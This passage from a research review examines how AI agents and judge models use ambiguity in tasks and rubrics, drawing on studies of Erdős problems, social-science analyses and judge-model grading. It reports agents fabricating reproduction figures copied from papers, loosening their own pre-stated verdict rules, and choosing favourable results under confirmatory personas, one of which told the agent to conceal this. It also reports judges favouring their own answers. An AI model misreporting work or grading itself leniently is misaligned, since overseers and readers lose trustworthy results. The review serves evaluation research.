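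Feng and colleagues then consulted outside experts and learned that the listed problem was not the intended one. Bloom's site had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper by Erdős, but Erdős had misstated his own problem there. He had stated it correctly in a 1982 paper with András Hajnal and Endre Szemerédi, and in another paper from 1995. The intended problem is stronger because it allows the whole graph only $\aleph_1$ points. The model's construction uses $2^{\aleph_1}$ points, which is more, so it doesn't answer the intended problem.

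The definition of the gap assumes that the wording allows the intended reading. Here it didn't, so neither model exploited an ambiguity. A careful person working from the 1995 text would have made the same mistake.

### Erdős-728: closing an easy reading

Erdős-728 is a problem about how large the gap $k = a+b-n$ can be when $a$, $b$ and $n$ are whole numbers for which $a!\,b!$ divides $n!\,(a+b-n)!$. The problem had a visible, easy loophole, which is excluded by the theorem that mathematicians accepted as a solution.

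As worded, Erdős Problem #728 has a trivial solution. If $a = n$, then $k = b$, the two products are identical, and $b$ can be as large as you like. Sothanaphan (2026) notes in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* that easy families of examples exist unless $a$ and $b$ are restricted, for example to at most $(1-\varepsilon)n$ for some $\varepsilon > 0$.

The accepted theorem includes this restriction. It says that for any constants $0 < C_1 < C_2$ and $0 < \varepsilon < 1/2$, infinitely many triples satisfy the divisibility condition with $\varepsilon n \le a, b \le (1-\varepsilon)n$ and

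$$C_1 \log n < a+b-n < C_2 \log n.$$

Kevin Barreto obtained the proof by combining GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic. Sothanaphan describes the problem as the first Erdős problem that people regard as fully resolved by an AI system working autonomously.

The proof sets $n = 2m$, $b = m$ and $a = m+k$, so the question becomes whether $\binom{m+k}{k}$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$. One can check this separately for each prime $p$. By Kummer's theorem, the number of times $p$ divides $\binom{2m}{m}$ equals the number of carries when adding $m$ to itself in base $p$. A counting argument then shows that some $m$ produces enough carries for every relevant prime at once.

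In this construction, $a$ and $b$ are both very close to $n/2$, so it would also satisfy much stricter versions of the restriction. Someone who thought the added condition was slightly too weak would therefore have little reason to reject the result. The answer $a = n$, by contrast, works only if there is no restriction.

Some latitude remains, because "how large" doesn't specify how large an answer must be to count. Terence Tao observed that the same argument works for gaps up to $\exp(c\sqrt{\log n})$ for some small constant $c$, far larger than $\log n$.

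The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, but this doesn't show that the theorem is the one Erdős wanted. Asher (2026), in *DeepMind's Aletheia Erdos problem*, opened a discussion among Lean users about the 700-problem study. One of them, Joseph Myers, pointed out that formal proofs could help separate the 137 flawed answers from the 63 correct ones, but would help much less in deciding whether the correct ones had proved anything interesting.

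### Same estimates, different verdicts

The Erdős study can't show when an interpretation was chosen. Data analysis experiments can give better evidence of this if the agent has to write down a plan before it sees any results.

The human baseline for the most detailed of these experiments comes from a 2022 study by Breznau and colleagues, who gave 73 research teams the same survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, and 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis. The share of a team's tests that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in these conclusions, so two teams could get similar results and describe them differently.

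In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to two coding agents, Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5). In each run, the agent wrote a research plan of up to 750 words before running any analyses. It then carried out the plan, produced a table of estimates, and chose one of three conclusions: support, lack of support, or not testable. The required contents of the plan included countries, survey years, control variables and the statistical model, but not a rule for choosing among the three conclusions.

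Alizadeh and colleagues divide choices into two layers. The design layer covers the methods: what to measure, which countries to include, and which model to fit. The verdict layer covers how to draw a conclusion from the estimates, such as a rule that the hypothesis is supported if at least four of six coefficients are negative with $p < 0.05$.

They ran each agent 20 times under each of three instructions. One was neutral. Another told the agent it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. The third, which they call confirmatory, told it to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results that best fit the hypothesis. This third instruction was in tension with the task's general rules, which included "Do not tune results".

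Claude Code judged the hypothesis supported in 2 of 20 runs under the neutral instruction and in 18 under the confirmatory one. Its estimates changed much less. The share that were negative and statistically significant, as the hypothesis predicts, rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals. Codex judged the hypothesis supported in 3 runs under the neutral instruction and 5 under the confirmatory one, and its share of negative, significant estimates rose from 23.4% to 24.7%.

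Claude Code's use of ordinary least squares, the simplest regression method, fell from 60% of models to 22%, and its use of controls for the type of welfare state fell from 65% to 25%. These different methods produced few additional significant results in favour of the hypothesis, and the large change came when the agent interpreted the results.

### What the missing rule explains

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute Claude Code's shift to plans that left out a verdict rule, and not to runs that loosened one. Their counts allow a breakdown of the support verdicts. (The entries for plans with a rule follow by subtraction.)

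| Claude Code's plan | Support verdicts, neutral instruction | Support verdicts, confirmatory instruction |
|---|---|---|
| States a verdict rule | 0 of 11 | 6 to 8 of 8 |
| States no verdict rule | 2 of 9 | 10 to 12 of 12 |
| All runs | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

The plans without a rule account for 8 to 10 of the 16 additional support verdicts, which is at least half. Loosening was much rarer. Alizadeh and colleagues found three cases:

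- One run introduced a counting rule after the fact and declared support because 16 of 18 effects pointed in the predicted direction.
- Another acknowledged that its conclusion depended on the choice of summary statistic, then picked the more favourable one over the test that its own plan had made primary.
- A third stretched the significance threshold to accommodate a result with $p = 0.10$.

The explanation is incomplete, though, because the number of plans without a rule rose only from 9 to 12, so the extra omissions can account for at most three of the additional verdicts. The rate at which plans without a rule led to support changed more, from 2 in 9 to at least 10 in 12. The absence of a rule did little harm until the agent had an instruction to favour one conclusion. In terms of the earlier formula for a sometimes-generous grader, the instruction mostly increased $q$, the probability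 of choosing the favourable reading.

Codex's results point the same way. None of its 20 neutral plans had a section stating a verdict rule, and only 3 of those runs ended in support. Under the confirmatory instruction, 17 plans still had no such section, and the number of runs ending in support rose to just 5. The number of runs with an either-or rule in the plan or conclusion also rose, from one to five. These rules count the hypothesis as supported if *either* the number of immigrants already in a country *or* the rate of new arrivals has a significant negative effect. An either-or rule makes any-reading success part of the verdict rule, and it is just as lenient when stated in advance, although readers can then see it.

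Having a rule did not protect Claude Code either. At least six of the eight confirmatory runs whose plans stated a rule still ended in support, compared with none of eleven neutral runs. The agent loosened its rule in at most three of those six or more runs. The rules may have become easier to satisfy, since the number of runs with demanding rules, which require a minimum number of significant coefficients, fell from six to two. The agent may also have stopped applying its rules, since only 2 of 20 conclusions quoted one, down from 10. These explanations are hard to tell apart with so few runs.

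The jump from 10% to 90% also isn't a clean measure of interpretive latitude, because some of the 18 verdicts may fall outside the range of acceptable readings. A fair-minded reader might accept "16 of 18 effects point the right way" as support in a weak sense, but would probably object to replacing the plan's primary test with a more favourable one. There is also no agreed intended reading to compare the verdicts with. The nearest substitutes are the neutral runs and the human teams, which roughly agree. The two agents together reached support in 5 of 40 neutral runs (12.5%), and the human teams did so in 8 of 72 cases (11%).

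### When pressure to confirm produces false reports

An overlapping group of researchers tried a similar instruction on tasks with known answers. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) built 221 tasks from 54 published papers. In most of the tasks, an agent has to recompute a reported result from the original data and code. In ten tasks, the necessary data or code is missing, and the right answer is that reproduction is impossible.

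The researchers gave the agents the published paper and told them to prefer results that matched it. On the ten impossible tasks, Claude Code was then right 70% of the time and Codex 60%. In the other cases, the agents supplied plausible figures, often taken from the paper. These were false reports, not generous readings of the task, because no interpretation of "reproduce" includes copying the published number.

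The researchers compare these scores with 100% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex under ordinary instructions. However, Claude Code did not have the paper in the runs where it scored 100%. With the paper and no pressure to match it, Claude Code's score was already down to 63%, so the instruction did not lower it further. Codex did have the paper when it scored 90%, so its drop to 60% is better evidence that the instruction had an effect. Both figures come from ten tasks with three attempts each.

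The same instruction improved performance on other tasks, raising Codex's accuracy over all 221 from 62% to 74%, mostly because Codex gave up less often when the code failed to run. Having a target helped when it was reachable but did harm when the honest answer was that there was nothing to compute.

### Five personas and an auditor

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which four models produced 4,946 analyses of three data sets. The models had to test whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, whether AI assistance makes programmers slower, and whether people who watch more television news have policy views that match their stated ideology more closely. The football question comes from an earlier study of human analysts, in which 20 of 29 teams found significant evidence of bias.

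Bertran and colleagues removed one source of latitude by specifying the quantity to estimate, which for the football data was the adjusted difference in the probability of a red card. The analyst still had to choose how to clean the data, which variables to control for, which model to fit and how to calculate uncertainty. It then stated whether the "totality" of its analysis supported the hypothesis, but this standard did not specify which results would count as support.

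Each analyst also had one of five personas. The standard persona was neutral, the negative one suspected the hypothesis was false, and the positive one was already convinced it was true. The confirmation-seeking persona was instructed to search exhaustively through transformations, subgroups and models, use one-sided tests, and present the most supportive defensible analysis as the main result. The fifth persona was a stronger version, with instructions to make this the primary goal and not to mention it in the report.

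In pilot runs, some analysts invented their results or recalled published findings instead of analysing the data. Bertran and colleagues therefore added an AI auditor, a separate instance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 acting as a critical journal reviewer. It read the full transcript of each run, including code and intermediate output, scored the analysis on several aspects of method, and gave an overall verdict. It passed 3,303 of the 4,946 runs.

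On every data set, a larger share of runs supported the hypothesis under the strong confirmation-seeking persona, which told the analyst to search for support, than under the negative persona. The difference was 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for AI-assisted programming. Telling the analyst what to believe had much less effect, with only a modest difference between the negative and positive personas.

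The auditor caught much of the search. It rejected 53% and 57% of runs under the two confirmation-seeking personas, compared with 21% to 23% under the neutral, negative and positive ones. Among the runs that passed, the gaps between personas were narrower but still there. This is to be expected from an auditor that checks whether each analysis is sound. If some of the sound analyses available support the hypothesis, an analyst can pick one of them and pass.

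An auditor that sees one run at a time also can't tell how many others the user discarded. Requesting several runs and reporting a favourable one raises the chance of success just as trying several independent readings does, even if no analyst does anything wrong.

Bertran and colleagues also tested how much freedom remains when the method is specified. They gave AI analysts the documented method of one human team from the football study and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The resulting estimates clustered around the team's original figure, and the choices the documentation left open did not change the conclusion. This is only one example, and the models may well have seen the data set in training, but it suggests that many open choices can have little effect on a result once the main ones are settled.

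### Invited and uninvited generosity

In all three main studies, the number of successes depended heavily on something the task had left open. In the Erdős study, it was the meaning of the question. In the immigration study, the agents chose both their methods and what would count as support, but only the second choice changed the results much. In the persona study, the effects of these two choices are harder to separate, because the confirmation-seeking analysts also obtained smaller $p$-values on the football and programming data. Their instructions were more aggressive, which may be why their numbers changed while Claude Code's hardly did.

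Only the Erdős study has a roughly known intended interpretation, so it is the only one that lets us calculate the ratio of successes under any interpretation to successes under the intended one. It is also the study with no evidence that an interpretation was chosen late. The data-analysis experiments show that agents can let a preferred conclusion guide their verdict, but the large shifts occurred when instructions or personas asked them to do so. An agent that selects favourable results on request is following its user's instructions, even if it misleads readers of the report.

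Without such a request, the measured shifts are small. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave the agents only a belief about immigration, support verdicts rose from 2 to 5 of 20 runs for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 of 20 for Codex, and the average estimates did not move in the direction of the belief. Across both agents, support verdicts came from 5 of 40 neutral runs and 9 of 40 runs with a stated belief. That difference could easily be chance, but 40 runs per condition would also usually be too few to detect a real rise from 12% to 22%.

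## What do judge models do when the criteria leave room?

When a rubric doesn't settle a case, a judge model can either abstain or give a verdict based on an assumption of its own. Most give a verdict, often without stating the assumption. The clearest evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, whose travel-advice rubric allows either answer to win, depending on how its criteria are weighted.

### Winners the rubric doesn't support

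To see how judges handle such cases, Pan and colleagues generated 4,200 pairs of answers to simple questions, such as whether 66 or 11 is larger. A program checked each answer against five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, length and use of a required word. In 1,345 pairs the criteria conflict, meaning each answer passes at least one criterion that the other fails. In the remaining pairs, either both answers pass the same criteria, or one passes all the criteria the other does and at least one more.

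In the main test, the judges received a rule and a list showing which answer each criterion favoured, but not the questions or answers themselves. An answer won if it was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. If the criteria conflicted, the judge had to report that the result was undetermined. The rule banned majority voting and invented weights, so this test measures whether a judge can withhold a verdict when told to.

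Six open-weight models, running without step-by-step reasoning, correctly judged every pair that had no conflict. When there was a conflict, they still picked a winner at rates ranging from 9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81% (GLM-4-9B).

Many of these verdicts had little to do with the criteria. When Pan and colleagues swapped the two answers, GLM-4-9B picked whichever came first in 766 of the 1,345 conflicts, and Mistral never chose the same answer in both orders. Across the six models, the judges chose the same answer in both orders 577 times. Each time, they chose the answer that led on more criteria, even though the prompt had banned deciding by majority vote.

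Reasoning almost eliminated these violations. Three models that reasoned before answering broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts.

But ordinary grading prompts rarely contain such a rule. When the researchers asked the original six models which answer was better overall, and allowed ties, the models named a winner in 97% to 100% of the 849 conflicts. This didn't violate any instruction, but a person who saw only the verdicts couldn't tell that the rubric hadn't settled which answer was better.

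The test of GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI, is closer to real grading because the model had to read the answers and could explain its verdict or abstain. It judged 200 conflicts, each in both orders. With the explicit rule, it abstained all 400 times. Without the rule, it named a winner 176 times, and in 119 of those cases (29.8% of the 400) it gave no premise that would justify the choice.

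| Judges | What they saw | Instruction | Winners named on conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models without reasoning | Answers | Say which is better | 97–100% of 849 |
| The same six | Results for each criterion | Explicit rule | 9–81% of 1,345 |
| Three models with reasoning | Results for each criterion | Explicit rule | 2 of 9,720 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | Answers | Explicit rule | 0 of 400 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | Answers | Trade-offs unspecified | 176 of 400 |

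GPT-6.1-sol also tended to favor the answer that led on more criteria. It named a winner in 5% of cases where each answer led on one criterion, 66% where the split was two to one, and 96% where it was four to one. Many rubric authors would accept equal weights as a default, so these verdicts may often be what the author wanted. But the author can't check that assumption if the judge doesn't state it.

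The 29.8% figure comes from artificial tasks, and the two conditions differed in output format as well as in the rule. On real user requests from MultiPref, a data set of human comparisons between answers, the same model stated a premise more often. It did so in 29 of the 36 cases where it named a winner despite reporting a conflict.

### When a verdict is supported

Pan and colleagues propose a simple test. For each criterion $k$, let $x_k$ be $+1$ if it favours answer A, $-1$ if it favours B and $0$ if the answers are level. Let $W$ be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. Under a weighting $w$, A's lead over B is

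$$D(w) = \sum_k w_k x_k.$$

A verdict for A is supported only if $D(w)$ is positive for every $w$ in $W$, and a verdict for B only if it is always negative. Otherwise, the judge should abstain or state the extra premise it uses to decide.

In the travel example, A leads on naming two options and mentioning the cost, while B leads on choosing one option and staying within 12 words. One extreme weighting gives $D = 0.35 + 0.35 - 0.15 - 0.15 = 0.40$. The other gives $-0.40$, and the rubric allows every value in between. Since this range includes both signs, the rubric supports neither verdict. Majority voting doesn't help either, because A and B each lead on two criteria and equal weights give $D = 0$.

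Now suppose someone trims answer A to 12 words, so both answers pass the length criterion. A then leads on two criteria and B on one, so a judge that counts criteria would choose A. The range of $D$ is now $-0.05$ to $0.55$, which still includes both negative and positive values, so the verdict is still unsupported, though only just.

The judge can settle the original case by stating a premise. If it states that naming options and mentioning the cost should together get at least 60% of the weight, A leads by at least $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$ under every weighting that satisfies this premise. A wins, and the user can see why and reject the premise if they wanted a short answer.

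This approach leaves some comparisons without a verdict. Pan and colleagues tried it on 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a data set in which people scored pairs of AI responses on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. Without any added premise, the criteria settled 78.0% of the comparisons. Adding the premise that each criterion carries between 20% and 40% of the weight settled another 2.5%. These added verdicts contradicted the person's overall choice 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts that needed no premise. Abstaining on about a fifth of comparisons may be acceptable in a benchmark, but a training process that needs a score for every answer would need a much stronger premise.

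### Conflicts that disappear when the judge scores the criteria

A rule about weights doesn't specify how to apply each criterion. Pan and colleagues tested judges on 23 pairs of answers from MultiPref. For each pair, four human raters agreed on which answer was more helpful, which was more truthful and which was more harmless, and those criteria conflicted. The correct response under the explicit rule was always to abstain, but GPT-6.1-sol named a winner in 16 of 45 valid attempts, and three open-weight judges did so in more than half of theirs.

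Given the judge's own scores, none of these verdicts broke the rule. In each case the judge had scored one answer higher on some criteria and lower on none. The judge and the human raters now disagreed about the meaning of "helpful" or "truthful" instead of the weights, and the rule had no effect on how the judge interpreted those words.

People disagreed about these pairs too. For 7 of the 23, raters who agreed on which side each criterion favored still chose opposite overall winners.

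A verdict can depend heavily on whose criterion scores are used. When Pan and colleagues applied their rule to each MultiPref rater's own scores, the verdict contradicted that rater's overall choice 0.6% of the time. When they used the average scores of the other raters instead, the figure rose to 28.8% on the same 2,707 comparisons. A judge model is in the position of those other raters because its scores stand in for someone else's. Even a perfectly applied rule would therefore produce many verdicts that the intended reader rejects.

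### When several ratings are correct

The usual way to check a judge model is to compare its ratings with human ones. This assumes that each answer has one correct rating. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases where the criteria have several valid interpretations, so that a rater could reasonably give the same item more than one rating. For example, a comment may be toxic by the standards of one community but not another.

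Most rating tasks force a single choice, so a rater who thinks both "toxic" and "not toxic" are reasonable leaves the same record as one who had no doubt. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), shows that forced choices, even from careful raters, can't reveal which ratings the raters considered reasonable unless the options include one for every combination of ratings a rater might consider reasonable.

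Suppose 30% of raters call a comment toxic. Perhaps 30% consider it clearly toxic and 70% clearly not. Or perhaps only 10% consider it clearly toxic, while 40% think either rating is reasonable and half of those choose "toxic". The forced choices are identical, but in the second case half of all raters would accept "toxic" as a reasonable rating. A platform that removes comments once half of raters would accept that label should remove the comment only in the second case.

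Forced choices can also make the wrong judge model look best. If people tend to answer "not toxic" when both ratings seem reasonable, a judge that tends to answer "toxic" in those cases may score badly even if it agrees with people about which ratings are reasonable. Another judge that interprets the comments less accurately could score better because it also tends to answer "not toxic" when both ratings seem reasonable.

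Guerdan and colleagues tested the effect of making raters choose a single rating, using 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. They compared these forced choices with response sets, in which raters select every rating they consider reasonable. Judges chosen for their agreement with forced choices performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using response sets. A high agreement rate with human graders is therefore weaker evidence than it appears if the graders had to choose one rating when they considered several reasonable.

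### The same principles, different verdicts

Judges also disagree when the criteria are longer documents that describe how a model should behave. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), three judge models assessed whether answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The judges' agreement was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

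One dispute concerned a home-school curriculum designed to fit a family's religious views. The answer gave a detailed list of science topics but left out evolution and climate change. One judge, OpenAI's o3, found no scientific falsehood in it. The judges reached opposite verdicts because they differed over what makes an answer factual and reliable. The curriculum passes if "factual" means that every statement is true, but it probably fails if the word means that a student would get an accurate picture of science.

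*Mind the Gap* (2026) reports in its review of such work that the stress test deliberately used difficult scenarios that force a trade-off between values, and that strong disagreement among models' responses was a good predictor of problems in the specification itself. Everyday requests would probably produce fewer disputes.

*SpecEval* (2025) found much smaller differences between judges when it averaged over many answers. The judges assessed models against the published guidelines of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Nearly all of their average scores were within 0.05 of the mean across judges, although two judges could differ by more than 0.09 on the same model and guidelines. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the most permissive judge and GPT-4.1 the strictest.

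The two findings are compatible, because averages can hide disagreement about individual answers. If two judges each fail 20% of answers but never the same ones, their pass rates are identical even though they disagree on 40% of the answers. Similar averages may be enough for ranking models, but someone whose answer is being graded, or a developer who uses each verdict as a training signal, needs the individual verdicts to be reliable.

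Courts face a similar problem with statutes, and *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adapts two legal remedies. One is to revise ambiguous rules until different interpreters disagree less, much as an agency or legislature amends its rules. The other is to add interpretive constraints to the prompt, modelled on the canons judges use to interpret laws. According to the paper, AI training has nothing like appellate review, in which a higher court can examine the reasons for an interpretation and overturn it.

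Both remedies aim at consistency, which is useful, but consistent judges can still miss the intended reading because they could share the same lenient interpretation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a related risk they call monoculture, in which different models resolve an ambiguous expression the same way and alternative meanings go unnoticed. Pan and colleagues' test provides a small example. Its 577 stable choices came from five models built by different developers, and every choice followed the same banned rule.

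### How much the set-up matters

A judge's verdict can also depend on the prompt, the rating scale and the choice of model. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared 60 combinations of ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge decided whether 600 answers to very difficult exam questions were correct, checking them against verified answers.

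Average accuracy was 96.5%, and all 60 set-ups agreed on 429 of the 600 answers. The kinds of mistakes varied much more. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it accepts a wrong answer. Leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points, from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the most detailed one. Switching models changed it by up to 56.1 points.

These changes in leniency affect the reported pass rate much less than their size suggests. At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes about 21 errors on 600 answers. With the short prompt, about 17 of these would be false passes and 4 false failures, making the reported pass rate about 2.2 percentage points too high. With the detailed prompt, the errors would split about 11 to 10 and nearly cancel out. The 28.9-point drop in leniency therefore changes the reported pass rate by only about 2 points, and by the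 same arithmetic a 56.1-point change would shift it by about 4. Shifts of this size could still reorder two models with similar scores.

(The most lenient judge was Gemini 3.7 Flash, which may partly reflect favouritism towards a related model, since Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote all the answers.)

Set-up mattered much more on the 47 answers that the researchers classed as ambiguous. Two judges that differed only in their underlying model disagreed on 36.5% of these, compared with 17.5% for judges that differed only in prompt detail. An answer counted as ambiguous when fewer than 90% of the set-ups agreed about it, so some disagreement is built into these figures, and the comparison between models and prompts is more informative than either percentage alone.

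The numbers on a rating scale can affect how judges interpret it. In a separate task, Vaugrante and Hagendorff asked judges to rate the toxicity of sentences and then converted all the ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Judges that used a scale from −3 to 3 rated sentences 0.31 points too high on average. The researchers suggest that judges took zero to mean "neutral" rather than the midpoint between the least and most toxic. More detailed prompts reduced the error.

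Some apparent sensitivity is noise. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each, with the order shuffled. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. The rewording test used only ten questions with closely matched answers and based each majority on 20 trials, so chance could account for some of the changes.

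Judges can also fail to change their verdicts when the criterion changes. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) kept medical answers fixed but reversed the meaning of the grading criterion. A judge that applied the criterion would have reversed its verdict every time. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, did so for only 16.8% of answers from one model and 32.2% of answers from another. Larger current models may do much better, but stable verdicts don't show that a judge is following the rubric.

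### Sensitivity is different from a late choice

All of these studies hold the answer fixed and change something about the judge, and they show that judges set up differently apply different standards. A late choice of reading is a different problem, in which the same judge interprets the criteria differently depending on the answer it is grading. For example, a judge might reward brevity when it prefers the short answer and completeness when it prefers the long one.

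A consistently lenient judge overstates every model's success in a similar way, so an evaluator can estimate the bias by checking a sample of its verdicts. But if the judge's standard changes with the answer, the bias depends on which answers it grades, and correcting for the average bias won't remove it.

Because verdicts can depend on the set-up, a developer could try all 60 of Vaugrante and Hagendorff's set-ups and report the most favourable result. The developer would then be choosing the set-up after seeing the results, even if every judge applied its own standard evenly. On their data, this could move the overall pass rate by a few percentage points. Choosing a set-up separately for each answer would allow much more freedom, but it could affect at most the 171 answers on which the set-ups disagreed. Publishing results from many set-ups would make either kind of selection visible.

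Pan and colleagues' results offer some indirect evidence about whether judges reinterpret a rubric to suit an answer they favour. When criteria conflicted and a clear majority favoured one answer, GPT-6.1-sol chose that answer every time it named a winner, whichever criteria made up the majority. It seems to have applied one unstated rule throughout, because a judge that reinterpreted the rubric to suit a favourite would sometimes have chosen the answer that fewer criteria supported.

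GPT-6.1-sol judged the MultiPref answers both with and without the rule requiring it to abstain on conflicts, which allows a more direct check. If it had first picked a favourite and then adjusted its criterion scores to justify the choice, the rule would have given it a reason to report fewer conflicts. Out of 145 valid judgments each time, it reported 37 conflicts without the rule and 38 with it. It named a winner in 36 of the conflicts without the rule and in none with it. There is no sign that the judge adjusted its scores to get around the rule, but this is one model and a small sample, and the comparison can't exclude a preference that affected the scores equally in both conditions.

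## Do models judge their own work more generously?

A judge model would be most likely to bend a criterion in favour of an answer it wrote itself. Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to overrate its own output more than it overrates unrelated models' output. Several studies have found self-preference, but it also appears where criteria have only one meaning, so finding it doesn't show that judges are exploiting interpretive latitude.

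### Counting false passes

A judge that scores its own answers highly may simply have written good answers, or it may be lenient with everyone. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, deal with both possibilities by looking only at criteria that an answer fails. Let $O(J,G)$ be the share of model $G$'s failed criteria that judge $J$ wrongly passes, and let $S_J$ be the set of models outside the judge's own family. Their measure is

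$$\text{ratio}(J) = \frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S_J|}\sum_{G \in S_J} O(J,G)}.$$

If a judge passes 30% of its own failures and an average of 20% of unrelated models' failures, its ratio is 1.5. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The comparison excludes models from the judge's own family because the judge may favour those too, which would hide part of the bias.

Pombal and colleagues used two benchmarks that a program can mark, so that they could establish which criteria an answer really fails. IFEval contains instructions such as "no commas". LiveCodeBench contains programming problems, and each criterion is a test that the code passes or fails. A judge model can misjudge these criteria, but it has almost no room to interpret them.

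On IFEval, 11 of 12 judges had a ratio above 1, but most were only slightly above it, and only two results were statistically significant. The bias was clearer on LiveCodeBench, where eight of the 12 ratios were significantly above 1. The table shows six of the judges, including those with the highest and lowest ratios.

| Judge | Own failed tests that it passed | Unrelated models' failed tests that it passed | Ratio |
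|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.2 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

### GPT-5's ratio of 20

GPT-5's ratio is based on many cases, since it passed 128 of its own 337 failures. But the ratio is high largely because GPT-5 passed so few of the failures by unrelated models. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed the same share of its own failures, but its ratio is only 1.7 because it also passed 22% of the failures by unrelated models. The difference in percentage points, which is 36 for GPT-5 and 16 for Haiku, is less sensitive to a small denominator.

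The effect on GPT-5's total score is small because its code rarely fails. Wrongly passing 128 of the 5,685 tests would raise its pass rate by about 2.3 points.

GPT-5 was also the best coder of the 12 models, and a good coder's mistakes are harder to spot. To allow for this, Pombal and colleagues looked at tests that both GPT-5 and a rival had failed. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own work on these tests 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, and 12.3 times as often as Qwen 3 235B's. These estimates have wide margins of error, but both ratios are well above 1.

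Even this may not be favouritism, because a model that misunderstood a problem when it wrote the code may misunderstand it in the same way when it grades the code.

Panels of judges help somewhat. Pombal and colleagues took a majority vote of five judges from different model families. The ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20 when GPT-5 judged alone to 4.2 with the panel. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it fell from 1.8 to 1.3. On IFEval, no individual model's reduction was statistically significant.

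GPT-5's remaining advantage may not be self-preference, because four of the panel's five votes come from unrelated models. The panel's ratios for code by Gemma and Llama, which are much weaker coders, were below 0.5. We would expect this if the panel missed subtle errors more often than obvious ones.

### Does latitude add to the bias?

HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, leaves judges more room for interpretation because its criteria include qualities such as tone. It has no definitive verdict for each answer, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority vote of five judge models as the reference. A judge that interprets a criterion differently from the majority therefore counts as mistaken, even if its interpretation is reasonable.

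By this measure, six of the 12 judges overrated their own answers more than those of unrelated models, and four overrated them less. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.5. It passed 8.3% of its own failed answers and 5.4% of those from unrelated models.

The effect on scores was sometimes large. After subtracting each judge's average leniency, Pombal and colleagues found that Gemma 3 4B gave itself an extra 10.9 points out of 100. This small model agreed with the majority less often than any other judge. GPT-5 gave itself an extra 4.6 points, which could easily change the order of closely matched models. But five of the 12 judges were harsher on themselves than on the average model.

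If latitude adds to self-preference, the bias should grow as criteria become vaguer, but the evidence for this is weak. GPT-5's ratio was far higher on code than on medicine, but the tasks differ in too many ways for us to learn much from that comparison. Within HealthBench, criteria about the quality of communication showed no more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, which presumably leave less room for interpretation. Criteria with communication as their *theme* showed more, with odds about 6.5 times those for criteria with no theme, although the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 38.

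A direct test would have a judge grade its own answers and other models' answers, first under a loosely worded criterion and then under a precise one. If latitude matters, the judge's bias should be smaller under the precise criterion. None of the studies here runs this test, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports a related experiment.

Researchers had eight models answer 620 questions from practising doctors. The same models then ranked all eight answers to each question without seeing which model wrote each one. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank given by the other seven. Both rankings cover the same answer, so differences in quality cancel out.

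Every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average, with a range from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Scores don't always show the same preference, because a strict judge can give its own answer a low score and still rank it first. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but ranked them 2.22 places higher.

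In the main experiment, the judges had five criteria, including accuracy and clinical utility. When Ansari and colleagues removed the criteria for 100 of the questions, the bias was 1.26 places, almost the same as before. Removing the criteria may not have given the judges much more freedom to decide what makes an answer good, because the original criteria were already broad and the judges' rankings didn't have to follow them.

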